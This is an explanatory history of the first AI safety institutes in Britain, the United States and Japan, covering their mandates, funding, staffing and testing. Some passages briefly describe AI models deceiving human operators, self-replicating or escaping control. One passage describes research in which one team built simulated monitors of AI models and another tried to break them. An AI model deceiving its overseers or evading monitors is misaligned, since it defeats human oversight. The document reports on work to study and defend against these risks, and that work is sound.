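# The first AI safety institutes (2023 to 2024): how they were designed, what they did and what later bodies learned from them

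## What is an AI safety institute, and why did governments start creating them in 2023?

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed technical body that studies and tests advanced AI systems for serious risks. Most cannot regulate the companies that build these systems. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in late October and early November 2023, around a summit at Bletchley Park in England. Japan opened a third in February 2024. By the end of that year, Singapore, Canada, South Korea and the European Union also had bodies that did some or all of the same work. The British institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one has changed its name twice.

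### What the institutes test

AI safety institutes mainly study frontier models. Developers train foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, on huge amounts of text, images or other data, and the models can then do many different tasks. GO-Science (2023), the British government's science office, defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. This definition sets no fixed size or score, and a model that was at the frontier in October 2023 drops behind once better ones appear, so a body responsible for frontier models has to keep studying new ones.

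A safety evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or what a determined user can make it do, in an area where the ability could cause serious harm. Testers may ask the model hard questions about biology and have experts grade the answers, or set it to break into a computer system inside a closed environment. They may also play the attacker and try to get past its refusals, a practice called red teaming. The founding paper of the British institute, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), listed four areas for early tests:

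- abilities that help a malicious user, for example in cyber-crime, chemistry, biology or large disinformation campaigns;
- effects on society, such as biased outputs, manipulation and damage to trust in institutions;
- the strength of a system's safeguards, meaning the measures by which a developer stops a model from giving harmful help;
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators or replicating without human help.

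Pre-deployment testing means doing this before the public gets the model. The developer lets outside testers use a finished or nearly finished version, the testers run their evaluations and report back, and the developer then decides whether to release the model, change it or wait. The timing matters because the developer can still fix a weakness before release, but nobody can recall the copies of a model once a company has published it for anyone to download.

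The government hoped these evaluations would give an early warning and help ministers and companies make better-informed decisions. It wrote that an evaluation is not a pass/fail test, and that the institute would not designate any system as safe or be responsible for release decisions. It also conceded that evaluations might fail to find the limits of a model's abilities.

### What governments did not know

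In 2023 the companies did most of this testing themselves. According to the same founding paper, only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, developers followed no common standard, and neither governments nor other outsiders could verify the results.

Government had very little expertise in frontier AI. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, from which the institute grew. He wrote in its first progress report (2023) that when he arrived in June 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had roughly 1,500 civil servants, only one of whom was a frontier AI researcher. That researcher had three years of experience in the field and had paused his PhD to take the job.

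The UK government said that technical complexity, competitive pressure, legal issues and safety concerns kept knowledge inside the firms, and that developers had no clear channel for telling the state what they knew. Competition law and worries about intellectual property also limited what firms could tell each other. The institute was meant to be a trusted intermediary that could learn from all the firms and pass on what was safe to share.

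Prime Minister Rishi Sunak made the political case in a speech on 26 October 2023. He said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it, and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework" (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). Those firms had an incentive to build the best models fastest. He also argued that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. The founding paper explains that this is because the tests require very sensitive knowledge.

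The claim that only developers tested their models was somewhat too strong. ARC Evals, a non-profit, had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test, before release, whether their systems could replicate and adapt on their own. Hogarth's taskforce had named it as a partner seven weeks before the speech. But there were few such groups, and the point about secret knowledge applied to them as much as to the companies.

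Sunak also favoured an institute because he did not want to legislate yet. He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something not yet fully understood. An institute needed no new law, and it could build the understanding that a later law would require. His approach could be read as prudence or as a way to delay regulation, and the record of that autumn gives some support to both readings. When the summit closed a week later, Sunak acknowledged that "binding requirements" would probably be necessary but argued for moving quickly without laws for the time being, as Bracknell News reported in *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says*.

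### From a taskforce to three institutes

The British institute grew out of a taskforce with a rather different purpose. Ministers first mentioned the taskforce in March 2023, and on 24 April they gave it £100 million. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* listed its aims as national capability in foundation models, wide adoption across the economy and pilots in public services, with safety as the condition for public trust. It was then called the Foundation Model Taskforce. By 7 September it had become the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its mission was to evaluate risk. In November its safety research became the institute, while the work on adoption stayed in the department.

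The United States announced its institute on 1 November 2023, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) placed the new body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The institute would support the duties that President Biden had given the department that same week in an executive order on AI. Its tasks would include developing standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and providing test environments for outside researchers. The UK government formally launched its own institute the next day, calling it the world's first in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Sunak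 had promised it a week earlier.

Both announcements came during the Bletchley Park summit of 1 and 2 November, which produced two agreements, each joined by a different group. The better known is the Bletchley Declaration. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the 28 countries attending, including China, and the European Union agreed to it on the first day.

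The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) located "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones of the time, and some narrow systems whose abilities could cause harm. People might misuse a model deliberately, or unintentionally lose control of it because it does not act as they meant it to. The signatories considered both risks hard to predict because nobody fully understands what these models can do. They were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the chance that models would amplify disinformation, and they accepted that the harm could be "serious, even catastrophic". A separate passage about AI in daily life covers fairness, bias and privacy. The signatories resolved to build shared evidence and to work on evaluation metrics,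 testing tools and public-sector expertise, but the Declaration did not commit anyone to founding an institute or running tests.

A smaller group made the second agreement, which was about testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten company names, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. China was not part of the agreement. The participants accepted that models should be tested both before and after release. Governments recognised that they had a growing role in making sure outsiders evaluate the frontier models developed in their own countries, and they planned to share results where it was safe to do so. Most of the companies were American, so much of this work fell to the United States. The agreement was voluntary, but it gave the new institutes a job that leading developers had publicly endorsed. By February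 2024, UK AISI reported that it had "begun pre-deployment testing".

Japan followed on 14 February 2024, setting up its institute within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, with Akiko Murakami as director (Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, *Launch of AI Safety Institute*, 2024). Its provisional tasks were to examine standards and methods for safety evaluation and to work with the British and American institutes. The ministry listed nine ministries and agencies and four technical bodies as the main participants. The membership has since grown to 12 ministries and agencies and five related organisations (Japan AISI, 2025).

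### A definition, and a first wave of three

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, October 2024) describes the early institutes as technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers.

The paper gives a reason for each trait. State backing brings money and authority, and it probably helps in negotiations over access, since a company that refuses may face harder rules later. Technical staff let a government follow a field that moves faster than ordinary policy. The British institute had recruited Geoffrey Irving and the American one Paul Christiano, both well-known safety researchers. A narrow mandate leaves the rest of AI policy to other departments. A body that does not regulate avoids much of the procedure and political conflict that come with enforcement. These are plausible arguments more than findings,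 since no institute had yet existed under that name for a full year, and the paper often qualifies its claims with "likely" and "may".

In their account, the institutes have three functions: research, standards and cooperation. The research is mostly empirical work on how to measure and reduce risk. Standards work turns good practice into guidelines and protocols that companies and other governments can adopt. Cooperation connects states, firms and scientists, including through the summits and joint scientific reports. Evaluations are central because all three functions draw on them. Researchers develop a test, a test that works can become a common protocol, and a common protocol lets two governments compare results.

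Among the institutes of 2024, this description fitted the British one best. Araujo and colleagues noted that only the UK had published significant work on concrete evaluations. The American institute had detailed plans, while the Japanese one had announced that it would do no research and development of its own and planned to use evaluations from partners abroad. Araujo and colleagues also thought that passing or failing an evaluation should lead to predefined actions, which is hard to reconcile with the British institute's insistence that an evaluation is not a pass/fail test. The British view was closer to the practice of the time, because an institute that cannot stop a release can only inform whoever decides.

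They counted seven jurisdictions with bodies of this general kind but kept the term "first wave" for the UK, the US and Japan, whose institutes shared the traits above and had been strongly influenced by the process that led to Bletchley. The EU's AI Office tests general-purpose models and has a safety unit, but it is a different sort of institution because it also regulates the whole European AI market. They thought France, which gave innovation more weight than safety, might start a second wave. Singapore had given an existing centre a new role, but there was too little information to judge whether the centre's work had really changed. There had been no public news from Canada. They left out China's AI Safety Network because the state appeared to have little part in it.

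The boundary of the first wave is therefore firm on the European side but provisional elsewhere. Canada and South Korea both opened institutes in November 2024, a month after the paper came out, and South Korea was not among the seven. The paper describes its account as a simplified snapshot, and it is best used as one.

### The founders compared

The table covers the bodies in place by the end of 2024. France is absent because it created its national institute only in January 2025.

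| Founder | Date | Parent body | Initial money | Legal powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Launch 2 November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | £100 million for the taskforce, then annual funding | None |
| United States | Announcement 1 November 2023 | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | $10 million for 2024/2025 | None |
| Japan | Launch 14 February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Unclear | None |
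| European Union | Early 2024 | European Commission | €46.5 million | Enforcement of the AI Act, in phases |
| Singapore | New role for a 2022 centre, May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | $37 million in 2022, before the new role | None |
| Canada | Launch November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | C$50 million over five years | None |
| South Korea | Launch November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | 10 to 20 billion won a year (tentative) | None |

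The sums in the money column cover different periods and purposes, so comparisons between them need care. For the UK, Araujo and colleagues give "£100 million until 2030", which is less than ministers had promised. The £100 million was the initial investment in the taskforce. The government then promised to repeat the taskforce's 2024 to 2025 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. Even on the lower figure, the American institute started with less than a tenth of the British sum, although most of the frontier developers were in the United States.

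Each founder faced the same design questions. The parent body could be a ministry, a standards agency, a university or a research institute, each with its own working practices and budget rules. The scope could be limited to severe risks or include bias and other everyday harms, as it did in both the British and the American plans of 2023. Powers ranged from none to the enforcement role of the AI Office. Governments also had to hire people whom the companies wanted. The UK managed to do so, and UK AISI's *Our fourth progress report* (2024) reported over 30 technical researchers by May 2024. Bodies without legal powers needed the developers' consent to get access to unreleased models. The legal basis for the British, American and Japanese institutes was an executive decision in each case, which a later government could change or undo without asking the legislature.

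## How did the UK build a research organisation inside a ministry?

The British institute began as a unit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), with no legal identity of its own. DSIT was created in February 2023, two months before ministers funded the taskforce on foundation models. Over the next seven months the government renamed that taskforce twice, each time shifting its work further from promoting AI towards testing it.

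### From adoption to testing

Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who chaired the government's research agency ARIA, helped design the taskforce in the spring of 2023, according to TIME. In April it had money and a broad purpose but no head. On 18 June the government appointed Ian Hogarth as chair, reporting directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. Ministers promised the taskforce the same "agility and delegated authority" that they had given the Vaccine Taskforce, which obtained Britain's COVID-19 vaccines (UK government, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, 2023). They also made safety research a key focus for the months before the autumn summit, although the taskforce still had to build national capability in foundation models.

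Evaluating risk became the top priority with the September renaming, although ministers told the UK Parliament that they had announced the original £100 million to help the country adopt safe AI.

At the same time, Ollie Ilott, who had led the Prime Minister's domestic private office, became director and ran the civil service team. Hogarth also announced an advisory board, with Clifford as vice-chair. Its members included AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, and security officials such as the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

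In November the government made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute. Hogarth and the board stayed. The work on adoption went to policy officials elsewhere in DSIT, so the people who tested models no longer had to promote them, though the same ministry still did both. The government promised to start looking for a chief executive. Ilott continued to lead the institute as director and still had that title in January 2025, when TIME published Billy Perrigo's account of its first year, *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025).

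### The mandate of November 2023

The founding paper gave the institute three functions and an unusual mission for a government body, "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

- Evaluations of advanced systems came first. They covered general-purpose models and also narrow systems with a high potential for harm, whether developers published the models openly or restricted access to them.
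- Foundational research was the second function, and the institute was to take up only work that universities and companies could not or did not do. One example was the problem of evaluators underestimating what a system is capable of. Another was finding secure ways to adapt a model using sensitive data.
- The third was the exchange of information. Ministers imagined a process through which academics and the public could report harms, another through which companies could disclose facts about their systems to public safety bodies, and an international panel of experts to help with red teaming.

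The paper also made clear that the institute would leave regulation to others and release decisions to developers, and that it would not compete with private firms that sell AI testing. The government hoped companies would act on any risks the institute found, but did not require them to.

Part of this mandate soon lost prominence. Biased outputs were among the institute's early subjects for evaluation. But when the Technology Secretary renamed the institute in February 2025, he told UK Parliament that its work did not centre on deciding what counts as bias, and that the new name fitted the priorities the team had "always focussed on". His account is hard to reconcile with the founding text, although it may well describe how the researchers spent their time.

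### What was exceptional about the "start-up"

Hogarth called the Frontier AI Taskforce "a start-up inside government" in his first progress report, and the institute still uses a similar phrase. But according to the report's background note, the taskforce would play "by the same rules as the rest of government". DSIT's most senior official, the permanent secretary, was personally answerable for the money. The usual Treasury controls applied to spending, and the usual conflict-of-interest rules to appointments. People who left would face the standard restrictions on taking outside jobs.

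Parliament could question the people in charge in the normal way. Hogarth gave evidence to one parliamentary committee in September 2023, and the Secretary of State and the permanent secretary gave evidence to another in December. So the start-up depended mostly on people, political backing and speed. The government had promised delegated authority in its June announcement, but neither that announcement nor the September report stated how much the chair could spend or decide alone.

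A career official normally heads a unit of this kind, but the taskforce's chair, Hogarth, came from venture capital. He had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018 and knew many of the people he wanted to hire. Recruiting is the best evidence that his background mattered. After a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area, he wrote that researchers there had been telling their contacts to join, and that some had used up goodwill with company leaders on the taskforce's behalf. A career official without Hogarth's contacts would probably have found it harder to get this help.

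His background also brought a conflict of interest that few career officials would have had, because Hogarth was an early backer of Anthropic, one of the companies whose models he would be testing. The government required him to sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. The New York Times reported in 2026 that he sold his Anthropic stake after joining. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and at the time of the report it seemed it might soon be worth $900 billion.

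Hogarth ran the organisation with Ilott, who had managed teams in Downing Street and the Cabinet Office. Hogarth joked in the first report that he was still learning to speak "civil service", and he rated the work of building the civil service team as highly as that of building the technical one. Later directors had also worked in government. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, came from GCHQ, and Henry de Zoete had been the Prime Minister's AI adviser.

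Hogarth answered jointly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, whereas the head of a departmental unit would ordinarily answer to ministers through senior officials and reach the Prime Minister only through them. Sunak's interest clearly mattered, but much of its effect came before this reporting line existed. In May 2023, a month before Hogarth's appointment, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street, a meeting that a new unit in a new ministry could hardly have called. According to TIME's reconstruction of the meeting, he persuaded them to grant early access to their models.

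The prime minister's backing also brought in Ilott, whom Sunak released from his own office. It probably also made it easier to release classified information. Just before the Bletchley summit, the government published a discussion paper on AI risk that included previously classified material. Hogarth (2024) called this step unusual in *AI Safety Institute*, his third progress report.

An arrangement like this depends on who is Prime Minister. Sunak lost office in July 2024, eight months after the launch. The institute survived and kept its links with Downing Street through Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, who also became an AI adviser to Sunak's successor, Keir Starmer.

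**Pay and hiring.** Ministries generally fill permanent posts through open competition and set pay by grade. AI companies offered researchers far more than any grade would allow. The Frontier AI Taskforce reported in October 2023 that persuading leading researchers to join was the hardest challenge: "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission."

The institute paid well for a public body. By 2026, staff below the senior leaders could earn up to £145,000 a year, according to The Indian Express. But some had turned down packages worth millions of dollars, so this higher pay closed only a small part of the gap with what they could earn elsewhere. Leung took a big pay cut when she left OpenAI in October 2023 (Perrigo, 2024, *Jade Leung*).

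Other reasons must have mattered more. Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, joined the institute in April 2024 and set out his reasons that October in *Why I joined AISI*. He argued that safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, and that governments could help companies coordinate on safer choices. He expected to make more of a difference in technical work close to policy, which was even shorter of senior people than safety work in general. He was also uneasy about working at a company where his safety research might speed up AI. All but one of the people he consulted thought the institute was the better choice.

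His account makes it believable that the mission persuaded researchers to join, but he was one of those who did. Researchers who stayed with the companies might say they did so for pay, computing power or closer access to models.

Flexible terms made early hiring easier. Yarin Gal became research director while keeping his post at Oxford. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic, helped to plan the research before the summit and then returned to academic work. Two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, came on secondment to design tests of social effects. Such terms give a new team expertise quickly but also let people leave quickly. In October the taskforce announced that Rumman Chowdhury would lead its work on social harms, but by February she was no longer going to take up the role. The institute then hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead research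 on societal impacts. In May 2024 it announced an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit from the many specialists living there.

The government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), another technical team that later moved into DSIT, offers a rough comparison. It started in November 2023 with 30 people and had 43 of its planned 70 in September 2024, according to Civil Service World's *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT*. The minister responsible, Clark (2024), explained in *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence* that recruitment had paused before the general election. So the government could hire a few dozen technical people within a year outside the institute too. The institute's recruits stand out for their seniority and because few people in the world had done the same work.

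A research team in a ministry would normally have to rent or buy computing power through the department. The taskforce first worked with the data science team at 10 Downing Street, and the founding paper then promised priority access to the AI Research Resource, a national pool of computing power that would include the Isambard-AI supercomputer at Bristol. Hogarth, writing before the supercomputer was finished, expected this access to fundamentally change the projects his researchers could take on.

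There is less evidence that computing power mattered in the first year. The institute ran its early tests of companies' models through connections to the companies' own computers. Perrigo found in January 2025 that it still lacked the infrastructure, expertise and access needed to examine the weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) of frontier models. Public computing was more useful for experiments on models the institute could run itself, which would have been hard to do at any scale without it.

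Using outside contractors and partners was the smallest departure from normal practice, since ministries routinely buy outside expertise. The taskforce relied on them heavily, with 11 partner organisations by the end of October 2023 and over 20 by February 2024. Trail of Bits, a security firm, worked on the links between AI and cyber-attack. Apollo Research studied how people might lose control of AI systems, including through deceptive alignment, where a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others.

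The partners mattered most before the summit. On 30 October the taskforce was 18 weeks old, and two days later it was due to show ministers ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. It had been working with partners to prepare them, and such a new team probably could not have covered all four areas alone.

### How many people worked there

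In the early progress reports, Hogarth measured growth mainly by the research team's total years of experience in frontier AI, so one senior recruit could count for as much as several junior ones. When the taskforce announced in October 2023 that it had tripled its research capacity, this matched the rise from 50 years of experience to 150. Headcounts were published later. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bhatti, 2024), a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, gives the only broader total from this period, and that figure includes the department's AI policy officials.

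| Date | Technical researchers | Other figures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 years of experience | Frontier AI Taskforce |
| 7 September 2023 | No headcount | 50 years of experience | Frontier AI Taskforce |
| 30 October 2023 | No headcount | 150 years of experience | Frontier AI Taskforce |
| 5 February 2024 | 23 | 168 years of experience in January | Hogarth |
| 19 February 2024 | No separate figure | Roughly 200 officials in the institute and the AI Policy Directorate together | Bhatti |
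| 20 May 2024 | Over 30 | None | UK AISI |

The February figure of 23 was probably the whole technical team. The institute's list of past posts describes the 23 as "new researchers" since October, which would make the team larger, but the total experience rose by only 18 years between November and January, and the May figure was "over 30".

In February 2024 Hogarth aimed for a team of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. By May he had more than 30. The AI Safety Institute did not publish a headcount when it reviewed its first year that November, so it is unclear whether he met the target. The organisation kept growing. In 2026 the AI Security Institute claimed more than 100 technical staff in addition to its policy, operations and strategy teams, while The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees in all. The two may have counted at different times or defined staff differently.

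Even by the smaller counts, the hiring changed what the government could do. In June 2023 the lone researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, advised the Secretary of State on policy. A year later DSIT had a team large enough to run tests in several areas at once, led by people who had done similar work at the companies. In the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth called it one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world. That was his own comparison, but it is plausible because few such teams existed.

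### Safety cases, grants and open calls

The institute spent most of its first year building tests, and a later section covers the results. When Irving was deciding whether to join, he asked what he would work on if others were already handling evaluations. Someone asked him for his own ideas, and he filled a whiteboard with topics. He then spent most of his time on safety cases.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. If a model fails a set of hacking tasks in an evaluation, anyone using that result in a safety case also has to explain why those tasks were the right ones, whether someone with more skill or better tools could have got better results from the model, and why the remaining risk is acceptable where the developer plans to use the model.

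Irving worked on safety cases about loss of control, which become harder to make as models improve. For a weak model, it may be enough to show that it lacks the ability to cause severe harm. Once a model is capable enough to cause such harm, the case has to rest on other grounds, such as safeguards that limit what the model can do or evidence about how it will behave. Misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, becomes a concern at this stage. Irving was mapping out which arguments might work at each level of capability. This was still research and did not produce approvals for particular models.

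The institute set up a safety case team soon after Irving arrived and later split it into several teams, for reasons he explained in *Reflections on AISI* (Irving, 2026). For some risks, such as help with biological weapons, developers broadly agree on the threat and have put defences in place, so the institute can attack those defences and report the weaknesses. But experts disagreed about whether and how loss of control could happen. When the institute began research on AI control, which looks for ways to keep a model in check even if its aims are wrong, no developer had defences to test, so one group of researchers built simulated defences and another tried to break them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced defences of this kind, in the form of monitors.

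Irving thought alignment, the problem of giving a model the right aims, was even subtler. A single team writing safety cases could not easily cover risks at such different stages.

The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, also paid others to do research. Hogarth had argued in May 2024 that many risks come from the way people deploy a model, so governments should also ask how resilient society is. This idea became the systemic safety programme, which let the institute fund work on subjects in which it had few researchers of its own. In October 2024 the institute invited universities, companies and civil society groups to apply for up to £200,000 each, and in April 2025 it announced 20 awards, worth at most £4 million in total.

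Two other schemes in late 2024 supported the institute's own testing more directly. The institute put out an open call for collaborators on safeguards, evaluation methods and safety cases. It also ran a bounty programme that paid outsiders to devise new tests of dangerous abilities or to write better agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in many steps. Without good scaffolding, a model may look less capable than it would be if a skilled attacker were using it. The institute's funding of outside research later grew, and by February 2026 it and its partners had put together £27 million for alignment research and chosen 60 projects.

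Some of the expertise also spread within government. While at the institute, Wallich and a colleague developed training that he says, in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, has reached over 400 civil servants.

### Lessons about state capacity, and how far to trust them

Several insiders have cited the institute as an example of how to build state capacity, a government's ability to carry out a task with its own people and tools. Clifford told ChinaTalk that he was surprised how much of an outlier the UK had been in building such capacity for AI. In *The Codemakers*, Bektimirova interviewed Herbie Bradley, a former member of the institute's technical staff, about the institute's lessons for building state capacity.

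In his 2026 reflections, Irving says he thinks friction with the rest of government fell over time because a team that gets results from its freedom to work differently tends to be given more of it. When he left DeepMind, he assumed that most good safety research belonged inside the companies, where researchers have more computing power and deeper access to models. He now calls that "a bad take" and argues that company teams tend to explore a fairly narrow set of strategies, which leaves plenty for others to try.

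The first lesson is plausible but hard to test, because Irving names no specific rule that the government relaxed. Ministers might also have given the institute more freedom because AI had become more important to them. The institute already had some influence before it had many results. In Irving's first few days in 2024, colleagues asked him to check the technical wording of the commitments that companies were to sign at the Seoul summit. His expertise and the institute's place in government are enough to explain that request. It is more likely that Sunak's backing provided the first freedoms and that the results helped the institute keep them after he left office.

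All these witnesses had reasons to describe the institute favourably. Clifford helped to design the taskforce. Irving was leaving for a new non-profit but staying on as an adviser, and he used the same essay to look for his successor. Hogarth wrote his progress reports partly to recruit staff, and included links to job applications. Their accounts are good evidence of what the institute did and when, but weaker evidence of how well it worked. In May 2024, Hogarth's only reference to obstacles was that he would let readers guess at the bureaucracy the team had overcome. Other governments could have used the details.

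In May 2024, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee praised the institute's "impressive and growing" team and wanted the next government to keep empowering it to recruit, Research Professional News reported. The committee was less confident about the institute's access to future models, which it called a major concern. Its praise carries weight because its members had no stake in the institute's reputation, but it is stronger evidence of good hiring than of good results.

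A House of Lords committee had been more critical in February. It thought the government's approach to AI took too narrow a view of safety, and it warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which public bodies come to serve the companies they oversee (from SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024)). The warning was about policy on language models in general, but it is relevant to how the institute recruited. Its senior staff had worked for the companies it tested, and its founding paper set out plans for those companies to lend it more people. The institute could hardly have acquired the skills as quickly any other way. The ordinary rules on conflicts and later employment, which a start-up would not have had, were therefore useful protections.

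In an outside account for TIME, Perrigo credited the institute with world-class testing and with winning the industry's respect remarkably quickly, but found that it had not yet proved that its tests made AI systems safer. The institute often kept its results private, along with whether companies had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. Outsiders could see whom it had hired and that it had evaluated 16 models in a year, but they had much less evidence of whether developers had changed their models because of its work.

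## Why did the United States put its institute in a standards agency, and what followed from that?

The British institute was directly part of a ministry, while the American one belonged to NIST, the federal government's measurement laboratory and an agency of the Department of Commerce. NIST maintains reference standards for quantities such as mass and time. It also writes technical guidance, including much of the cybersecurity guidance that American organisations use. It does not regulate companies, so they mostly follow its guidance by choice.

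NIST typically publishes a draft for public comment, revises it, and sometimes asks for a second round of comments before issuing a final version. Formal technical standards usually come from other organisations, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members negotiate a text until they agree. The negotiators often draw on NIST's documents.

NIST had already used this method for AI. In January 2023 it published the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. Araujo and colleagues note that Japan aligned its AI guidelines for business with the framework. When the Biden administration wanted a body to test frontier models, NIST therefore had staff who worked on AI and an audience abroad. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's founding announcement, Secretary Gina Raimondo said the institute would build on NIST's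 "long history of developing standards".

### An institute without a new law

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order directs federal agencies in using powers and money they already have. This one told the Secretary of Commerce to produce guidelines to help developers run red-teaming tests, especially on dual-use foundation models. The order defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. Its three examples were making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyber-attacks, and escaping human control through deception.

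The department also had to start work on benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities and work with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation to help make testing environments available. NIST later published a page matching these duties to what it had produced.

The department created the institute to carry out this work. It could announce the institute within days of the order because, unlike an independent agency or a regulator with new powers, the institute did not need legislation from Congress.

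Three months after the institute was announced, NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* still said it "will be established". This may be why Nextgov/FCW's *NIST’s new AI safety institute to focus on synthetic content, international outreach* (2024) dates its founding to February 2024, while most other accounts give November 2023.

### Ten million dollars and about a dozen people

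Congress did set aside money for the institute in its March 2024 spending legislation, but only up to $10 million. The same legislation cut NIST's overall budget by about a tenth.

In October 2024 Araujo and colleagues counted around a dozen staff at the American institute and dozens of researchers at the British one, which already had more than 30 technical researchers in May. The funding gap was also large, though smaller than the headline figures suggest. If the British government had spread its £100 million evenly over the seven years to 2030, it would have spent about £14 million a year, nearly twice the American sum at the exchange rate of the time, but ministers had promised more than that.

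Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as director on 7 February 2024. Kelly had worked on the executive order as an economic adviser in the White House. Elham Tabassi, who had led NIST's work on the risk management framework, became chief technology officer.

In April the department added five more people to the institute's senior staff. Paul Christiano became head of AI safety, to design and run tests of frontier models. He had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers, and had founded the research organisation that ARC Evals grew out of. Adam Russell became chief vision officer, Mara Quintero Campbell acting chief operating officer, Rob Reich senior adviser and Mark Latonero head of international engagement.

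Christiano's appointment caused a dispute before the department announced it. In March 2024 the technology news site VentureBeat, citing at least two anonymous sources, reported that some NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign. The sources said staff feared that his ties to effective altruism would damage the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and it has funded much research on catastrophic risk from AI. One of the sources also alleged that officials had rushed the hiring. The appointment went ahead.

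The episode does point to a difficulty with putting the institute in NIST. NIST's influence depends on companies, academics and officials trusting it to be neutral. But few people in 2024 knew how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and many of those who did came from the AI companies or from a small community with strong views about AI risk. Britain hired from the same groups, but into a new team with no established scientific staff to object.

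### What the institute said it would do

Kelly's early public statements were broad. In March 2024 she said she wanted the US institute to become the "leading safety institute in the world", and Nextgov/FCW reported that it would focus on monitoring synthetic content, meaning text, images or sound generated by AI. She had good reason to mention synthetic content, because the executive order had given the Commerce Department work on it too, but this work had little to do with whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

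The strategic vision of May 2024 put the testing of advanced models first. The institute based it on two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. It also named the obstacles it wanted to address, which, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce, included the lack of standard metrics for frontier AI, underdeveloped methods of testing and limited coordination within and between countries. It set three goals:

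- to advance the science of AI safety;
- to articulate, demonstrate and disseminate the practices of AI safety;
- to support institutions, communities and coordination around AI safety.

For its science goal, the institute planned to test advanced models before release and study how they behaved afterwards. It also wanted to improve methods for detecting synthetic content, securing models and building safeguards. The practices goal was closest to NIST's traditional work, because it meant turning research into guidance that developers could use. Kelly combined these two goals in slides for NIST's advisory committee that June, describing the mission as advancing the science and "the implementation and adoption of that science" (NIST (2024)). The last goal covered work with other governments and outside researchers and evaluators.

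The institute worded its plan cautiously, writing that it aimed to launch a range of projects, "some of which may seek to" do the things it listed. This caution was realistic for an institute with about a dozen staff.

NIST also kept some closely related work outside the institute. A week after the vision came out, it launched ARIA, a programme that tests AI with attention to how people use it and how it affects them. Its plans included evaluating models, as the institute's did, but it was a separate entity. In the same year, NIST published a profile for managing the risks of generative AI and a plan for international work on AI standards, neither of which came from the institute. An outsider could easily have mistaken all of this for the work of one body.

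### The consortium

A team this small needed outside help, and Raimondo asked for it when she announced the institute. "We can’t do it alone, the private sector must step up," she said at Bletchley Park, according to Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute*. The next day NIST (2023) invited organisations to join a consortium, which it called a core element of the institute. To apply, an organisation with relevant technical skills had to send a letter of interest by 2 December, according to ANSI's *NIST Issues Call for Participants in New AI Safety Consortium* (2023). NIST also held a public workshop in November.

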